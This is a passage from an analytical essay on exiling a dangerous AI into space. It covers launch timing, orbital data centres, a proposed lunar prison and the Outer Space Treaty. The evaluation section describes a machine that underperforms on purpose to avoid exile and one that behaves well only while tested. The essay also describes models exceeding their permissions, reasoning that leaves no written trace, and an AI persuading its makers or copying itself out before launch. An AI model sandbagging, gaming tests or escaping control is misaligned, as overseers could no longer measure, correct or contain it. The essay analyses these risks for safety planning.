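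The computers on a waiting rocket have to be able to run a model that nobody has trained yet, so engineers would have to keep replacing them. A rocket that used Jupiter's gravity to gain speed, as New Horizons did, could also launch only about every 13 months, when Earth and Jupiter return to a suitable position. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow nearly tenfold between one opportunity and the next. A rocket to the Moon would not depend on Jupiter's position.

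People would have to prepare without knowing when they would need the rocket. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but not the most likely outcome. He argues that a good plan must be achievable by then and still work if the crucial events come later. A new spacecraft would take too long to build, but one kept ready could meet both requirements if somebody were willing to maintain it for decades, perhaps without ever using it.

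### Growth after launch

A machine launched below the human level could still surpass it during the flight. New Horizons took about eight and a half years to reach Neptune's orbit, and an AI could change a good deal in that time without any new parts. It could write better programs for itself, record which methods worked, and compress its knowledge to run faster. If it had access to its own weights, it could retrain them on what it learned. It could also spend longer on each problem.

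Some evidence suggests that gains of this kind can be large. METR's researchers at Anthropic ruled out additional computing power as the source of the recent speed-up. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Zvi, thought that more efficient use of computers accounted for a very large part of it. But Anthropic found its improvements by running experiments in huge data centres, which a machine on a spacecraft could not do.

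Suppose a training run takes 10,000 chips one month on Earth. A spacecraft with 100 such chips would need 100 months to do the same run, even if the model fitted in its memory and nothing broke. New Horizons took about that long to reach Neptune's orbit. Power would be an even tighter limit. The generator on New Horizons supplied about 250 watts at launch, less than one modern AI chip uses. A machine on that craft would have to be much smaller or run very slowly.

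The machine would need new hardware to train a much larger model, run thousands of copies at once or test ideas as fast as a data centre could. It could get that hardware only by mining and manufacturing, or by persuading someone to send it. Leaving out factories and spare power would therefore slow its growth considerably, but nobody can say in advance how much better software could improve it on its existing hardware. A machine launched just below the human level might need only a small improvement to surpass humans.

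### Rivals a few months behind

The timetable also has to allow for rivals, because several companies build models of similar ability. When Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was two months old. If OpenAI had sent GPT-5.2 into space on the day the model was finished, a rival would have surpassed it before the craft reached Mars.

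The protection from a launch therefore lasts only as long as the lead of the company that gives up its machine. If the nearest rival is six months behind and the spacecraft takes 50 months to build, the rival has an equal machine 44 months before the launch. If a rocket can instead leave after three months, the launch comes three months before the rival catches up.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, set another limit. If the best of them trail the best closed models by a year, then after that year thousands of people could have a machine as capable as the one in space, and no government could collect all the copies. A longer lag would help only if people used the time to make the next machine safe or agree not to build it.

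AI companies also have internal models more powerful than any they have released, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders who watched only public models would start the countdown late. The company would know sooner, but it would have to volunteer to send its most valuable product into deep space.

### Whether the machine would let itself be measured

A test shows what a system did, which may be less than it can do. Engineers may have given it poor tools or too little time. A system could also do badly on purpose if it understood that a high score would lead to exile. This would be rational for almost any machine that wanted to stay.

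Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The most likely explanation is that training improved the model, but a model that recognised the test and behaved well only during it would get the same score.

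Supervisors can look for such intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This becomes less useful as models do more without writing anything down. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's 50 per cent horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra could therefore do longer tasks than they expected without leaving a record of how, though this does not mean that it hides anything.

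The machine could also affect the decision without deceiving anyone. In separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of the computing power and 40 per cent of the staff. People who depend on a machine this much will look for reasons to delay its launch, and they may ask the machine to help them evaluate the evidence.

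A rule fixed in advance, with a named test and a score that triggers the launch, would make such delays harder. But the machine would also know which score to stay below. People could instead base the rule on something the machine can't fake, such as the amount of computing used to train it. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of computing produces a more capable machine, so people would have to keep lowering the limit to launch at the same level of ability.

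## Computers in orbit, isolation on the Moon and the law, 2025 and 2026

Companies have started sending AI chips into space to use the sunlight there. By the end of 2026, two of them had flown small tests of an orbital data centre, a group of satellites carrying computers that run or train AI. A third had permission to launch a million satellites. None of these companies is trying to exile a dangerous machine, and nobody keeps a rocket ready to do so. Their work matters to the exile plan because it shows how hard it is to keep AI running off Earth, and it might one day let people train an AI entirely in space.

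### What has flown and what companies have promised

The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, in November 2025 and trained a small model in orbit, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its own AI chips, which together have roughly the computing power of one server. The satellite will spend about a year answering simple questions.

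The satellite is part of Project Suncatcher, which Beals introduced as a "moonshot" in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). Google had planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Jewett reported in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026) that Google has since booked a much larger rocket, Blue Origin's New Glenn, for more Suncatcher satellites.

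In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. Fewer than 15,000 active satellites were in low orbit at the time. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power.

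The FCC approved the application on 25 November. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deadlines, but the FCC requires it to have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half the satellites by 2038 and all of them by 2040, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that the company has told investors it expects to start as early as 2028. In December Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, according to Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*.

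SpaceX's licence for one million satellites requires only one in the first seven years, so it is weak evidence that the rest will follow. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse it. The objections listed in the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) are about collisions, debris and failed disposal, and none is about the satellites running AI.

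### Sunlight, heat and the price of a launch

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) explain why Google is interested in running computers in orbit in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. The Sun gives off more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity generates in electricity. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel gets almost constant light and collects up to eight times as much energy a year as a panel at middle latitudes on Earth. Google would use this power in orbit and send down only the results, whereas older schemes would have beamed the power itself to the ground.

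Political opposition to data centres on Earth helps the case for computing in orbit. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November.

Google's example design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. Chips that share the work on one model exchange so much data that each link between satellites would need to carry about 10 trillion bits a second, while the laser links that satellite makers sell today carry 100 billion at most. The satellites have to fly close together to reach that rate because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby satellite catches much more of its light.

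Heat is a harder problem than it sounds, because space is cold but a vacuum carries no heat away. A satellite can only radiate it. For a flat panel of area *A* that radiates from both sides,

*P* = 2εσ*AT*⁴

Here *P* is the heat it sheds in watts, *T* is its temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is about 0.9 for a good coating. To shed one megawatt at 27°C, the panel needs about 1,200 square metres, which matches the industry figure that Saxena cites. A gigawatt, the power used by the largest data centre campuses on the ground, would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. Running the panels at 60°C would cut that area by a third, although sunlight on them would add some of it back. Google's test satellite can't yet shed its heat fast enough, so its chips run for about 15 minutes and then shut down to cool.

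Radiation looks more manageable. Google's researchers fired protons at their chips until the dose far exceeded the 750 rad they expect over five years in low orbit. The memory began to malfunction at about 2,000 rad, and radiation did no permanent damage to the one chip they exposed to 15,000 rad. The chips also made silent errors, wrong results that nothing flagged, about once every 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, each chip would make about nine of these.

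Silent errors hardly matter for answering questions, since they spoil about one answer in three million. Training is different, because thousands of chips work on a single model for weeks. Among 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur every six minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study. Their figures apply only to low orbit, where Earth's magnetic field keeps out some of the radiation, so they don't show that the same chips would survive in deep space.

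The table shows the cost of launch, using Google's estimates for satellites that have the same mass per unit of power as SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini and last five years.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt for each year of use |
|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9 now) | $14,700 |
| $300 | $1,200 |
| $200 | $810 |

An American data centre pays between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity, so launching at $200 a kilogram would cost about as much as the electricity it replaces. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites and chips.

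Google's researchers think the launch price could fall to $200 a kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. At that rate, a price of $1,800 a kilogram at a total of 400 tonnes would fall to about $200 after another 370,000 tonnes, which is almost ten doublings (1,800 × 0.8^9.85 ≈ 200). Launching that much would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or 180 a year for a decade. Starship is still in testing, and one of its boosters exploded in November.

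Elon Musk has been much more optimistic. He said in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. Wondrasek (2026) points out in *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* that SpaceX itself has been less confident when warning investors about the technical difficulties.

The difficulty of repair may be the most important limit for exile. On Earth, technicians replace failed chips. In orbit, the easiest remedy is to launch spares. If 5 per cent of the chips fail each year, an operator who wants 1,000 working chips after five years has to launch about 1,290. After fifty years without repairs, fewer than 100 of those would still work. A company can replace its satellites long before then, but a machine on its way to another star would have to cope with the losses.

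### Close, connected and built to serve

Orbital data centres are the opposite of exile, since they earn money only if people on Earth can use them all the time. Google's satellites fly about 650 kilometres up, and their signals take about two thousandths of a second to reach the ground. The Moon is nearly 600 times as far away.

The connections are also fast. SpaceX's data centres would send their traffic by laser to its Starlink internet satellites, which would relay it to ground stations. In 2023 NASA demonstrated a laser link from low orbit to the ground at 200 billion bits a second. At that speed, a model with one terabyte of weights could be downloaded in 40 seconds, compared with about 250 years on the slow link that would suit an exiled machine.

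Most of these satellites will not stay in space. Google's test satellite will burn up in the atmosphere within about six years. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) discusses moving satellites that no longer work into orbit around the Sun, which would take their computers away from Earth permanently.

### Whether hardware in orbit is safer

Some people nevertheless hope that moving AI off Earth will make it safer. If data centres, mines and factories all went into space, a clear line would separate AI from the only planet people can live on, and AI and people would compete less for resources.

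Satellites are also hard to hide, whereas a government can put a data centre on the ground in an ordinary warehouse or a tunnel. SpaceX has not published the power of its Starlink v2 mini satellites, but outside observers estimated from their brightness and other measurements that each has about 105 square metres of solar panel. Google's researchers used this to estimate a power of 28 kilowatts. An inspector with a telescope could estimate the power of every data centre in orbit in the same way, and so get an upper limit on how much computing each one does.

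Inspectors can't tell what a computer is running from how much power it has, though. On Earth, they can walk in, examine the machines and take the disks. They can't do that 650 kilometres up, so they would depend on what the operator told them.

The machines would also be harder to switch off in orbit. On Earth, a government can cut the power to a building or send in police, but a satellite gets its power from the Sun. People would have to send a shutdown command, which might fail if a hostile program had taken over the satellite. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that system software will have to respond to each satellite's energy, temperature and position in orbit. The software would then make decisions that human technicians make on Earth, and anything that took control of it would also control the power and cooling.

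The number of satellites makes this worse. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works to keep space usable, calculates that if 99 per cent of a million satellites are disposed of correctly, 10,000 are not. Likewise, if 99.9 per cent shut down when ordered, 1,000 keep running. At 28 kilowatts each, together they could power roughly 20,000 modern AI chips. Missiles could destroy them, but the debris would threaten everything else in orbit.

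For now, people have one slow but dependable form of control, which is to stop launching replacement satellites from Earth. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the fleet would gradually disappear. Dependence on shipments of microchips would have restrained NASA's lunar factory in a similar way. Stopping launches would not help in an emergency, and it would be less effective if operators learned to repair and recycle satellites in space. SpaceX's application includes ideas for doing so, which the Secure World Foundation welcomes as a way to reduce waste.

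Data centres in low orbit seem slightly worse for safety than those on the ground. They have all the connections that let a misaligned machine do harm, and they are harder for people to reach. The hopeful view makes more sense for a distant industry with few links to Earth, but no company has a commercial reason to build one.

### A prison on the Moon

The Moon is far enough away to make physical return difficult but close enough for conversation. The plan by alby13 for a reactor-powered lunar prison is only one person's blog post, but it includes practical details that most supporters of exile leave out, so it is worth testing.

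Power is the first difficulty. The post gives no figure for the reactor, but in 2025 NASA asked industry for a lunar reactor that could produce at least 100 kilowatts. That would run at most about a hundred modern AI chips. A gigawatt campus on Earth uses as much power as 10,000 such reactors would produce. A hundred chips might run a finished model, at least slowly, but they would be far too few to train one at today's scale.

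The machine would therefore have to be trained on Earth and stay there until launch. If it were already a superintelligence when training ended, the most dangerous period would come before the Moon offered any protection. It could persuade its makers, or copy itself elsewhere, while engineers prepared the rocket.

People could avoid this by training it off Earth from the start, and orbital data centres might eventually help with that. If satellites weighed as much per watt as a Starlink v2 mini, a gigawatt of them would weigh about 20,500 tonnes, which is roughly a hundred Starship flights to low orbit at 200 tonnes each. A lunar site would need many more flights, because landing uses so much fuel, and enough power for nights that last two weeks. This is conceivable if launches become cheap, but then many other people could build such a site too, and they might not design theirs to confine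 an AI.

To keep the servers cool, alby13 suggests putting them in polar craters that sunlight never reaches. But scientists expect to find most of the Moon's ice in those craters, and alby13 wants to keep ice away from the machine. Another suggestion is to bury the servers and let the soil absorb their heat. But loose lunar soil conducts heat even less well than glass wool, so buried servers would overheat unless pipes carried the heat to radiators on the surface.

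The link is also hard to get right. alby13 describes exchanges of data with the machine in one place and a one-way link in another. With a one-way link from the Moon, people could not ask the machine questions but would still receive whatever it sent, including attempts to manipulate them. A two-way link would also let the machine learn from their replies which attempts work.

The far side of the Moon would isolate a machine better than the near side. The Moon always keeps the same face towards Earth, so a transmitter on the near side can reach half the planet at any time, while one on the far side can reach Earth only through a relay satellite. People could give that relay a very slow transmitter or switch the relay off.

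The post also proposes a dead man's switch that depends on a password from people on Earth. The signal delay would be far shorter than for a similar timer near Neptune, but the machine could try to win over whoever knows the password. alby13 would first test the arrangement with less advanced systems. That would catch ordinary faults such as a badly designed radiator, but a weak machine's failure to escape would be little evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

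Even if all of this worked, the Moon would confine only one copy of the system. A locked laboratory on Earth with the same reactor, slow link and switch would cost far less, and technicians could visit it. The Moon adds a barrier against physical escape, but a superintelligence would probably try other ways out first.

### Who answers for the machine after launch

Anyone who launches a machine to the Moon or another star has to deal with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Well over a hundred states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Its drafters were thinking of spacecraft that follow instructions, so almost every part of it is hard to apply to a machine with its own aims.

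Under Article VI, states are internationally responsible for what their governments, companies and citizens do in space. Companies need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. The United States does this mostly through licences for radio use, launches and imaging satellites, none of which really covers what a computer in orbit computes. In March 2026, the Secure World Foundation noted that the president had ordered the Commerce Department to design a process for activities that existing rules don't clearly cover. The foundation thought these could include orbital data centres.

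Releasing the machine is hard to reconcile with continuing supervision. A state that authorised a company to launch it would be approving a plan to make supervision impossible. The sentence about supervision covers only non-governmental launches, but a government that launched the machine itself would still have to ensure that its own activities complied with the rest of the treaty, and it couldn't do that for a machine it no longer controlled.

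A defender of release could point out that NASA will eventually lose contact with Voyager 1 for good, and nobody thinks the United States will then be breaking the treaty. The treaty also doesn't define supervision, so perhaps a careful review before launch and some tracking afterwards would be enough. This argument is reasonable for a probe that merely drifts, but much weaker for a machine that keeps making new decisions, especially if its launchers always intended to stop watching it.

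Exile complies with the duty to supervise better than release does, at least near Earth, because people intend to keep control of the machine. But the duty has no limit in distance or time, so once the machine was too far away to supervise, the state would be in the same legal position as if it had chosen release.

### Paying for the damage

Article VII makes a state liable for damage that its space objects do to other states or their citizens. The state that launches an object, the state that pays for the launch, and the state whose territory or launch site is used can all be liable for it. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state pays for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, it pays only if the damage was its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible".

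If a state releases a machine that comes back after 40 years and crashes into a foreign city, the state must pay for the damage, however long ago it gave up control. The amount has no upper limit, and the one-year period for making a claim starts only when the damage occurs.

If the machine instead wrecks another country's mine on an asteroid, the victims have to show fault. The machine is probably not a "person" whose fault counts, so they would have to argue that the launching state was at fault for launching it decades earlier. They would have a good case if the state had launched the machine because it thought the machine was dangerous.

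The law has a larger gap for self-reproducing probes. A state is liable for damage by the object it launched "or its component parts", and a probe that the launched machine builds from asteroid ore is neither. Lawyers could argue that the damage still goes back to the original launch, but the text doesn't settle the question. It is equally unclear whether the rules cover a machine that does harm only by radio, for example by persuading someone to build a weapon.

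Past compensation for damage caused by spacecraft offers little guidance. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. Money can compensate for an accident on that scale, but it would be meaningless after the kind of disaster that makes people consider exiling intelligent machines, because there might be nobody left to pay or receive it.

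### Keeping jurisdiction over a machine that has left

Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and any personnel on board, and being in space doesn't change who owns the object. This makes it difficult to legally free a machine. If the machine counts as an object, it still belongs to its owner when it reaches another star. Even if a court ruled it a person, it would presumably count as personnel and remain under the same state's jurisdiction. Only a state can register a space object, so the machine couldn't take over its own registration.

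A state could pass a law giving up ownership of the machine, and its lawmakers might feel they owed the machine this much. The machine would then belong to nobody, but the state would still be responsible for it and liable for any damage it causes, which no government is likely to find attractive.

Article VIII also protects the machine from other countries. If another state saw the machine turning back towards Earth and wanted to destroy it, that state would normally need permission from the one that had registered it. The other state could claim self-defence, but it would have to justify the claim when the spacecraft might still be years away and nobody knew its intentions.

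### Contamination and the duty to consult

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore space in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Space agencies apply this mainly to microbes, which is why they clean spacecraft before sending them to Mars. The treaty doesn't define contamination, however, and a machine that covered a moon with copies of itself would probably count, while a single machine that stayed on its spacecraft probably wouldn't. The article doesn't protect other civilisations as such, since only states that have joined the treaty have rights under it.

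The same article requires a state to consult other countries before it goes ahead with plans that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with their peaceful activities in space. A government that exiles a machine because it considers the machine dangerous can hardly claim it had no such reason. It would have to explain the danger to its rivals before the launch, while the machine was becoming more capable and the rivals were deciding whether they wanted it for themselves.

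Article IV of the treaty forbids nuclear weapons on the Moon, so the remote-controlled fusion bombs in Hippke and Learned's thought experiment would almost certainly be illegal, although a reactor would be allowed. Article II bars nations from claiming territory in space, so no government has the right to promise a machine half the Solar System in return for leaving peacefully.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty could help governments monitor a machine imprisoned on the Moon. It requires states to open their lunar installations, after reasonable notice, to visitors from countries that offer the same in return. Suspicious governments could check who was talking to the machine and whether anyone was putting it to work, but their visits would also bring more people within the machine's reach. The right applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so governments could not use it to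 demand an inspection of a spacecraft in flight.

A government that found the treaty too restrictive could withdraw, but only a year after giving notice. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow eightfold during that year.
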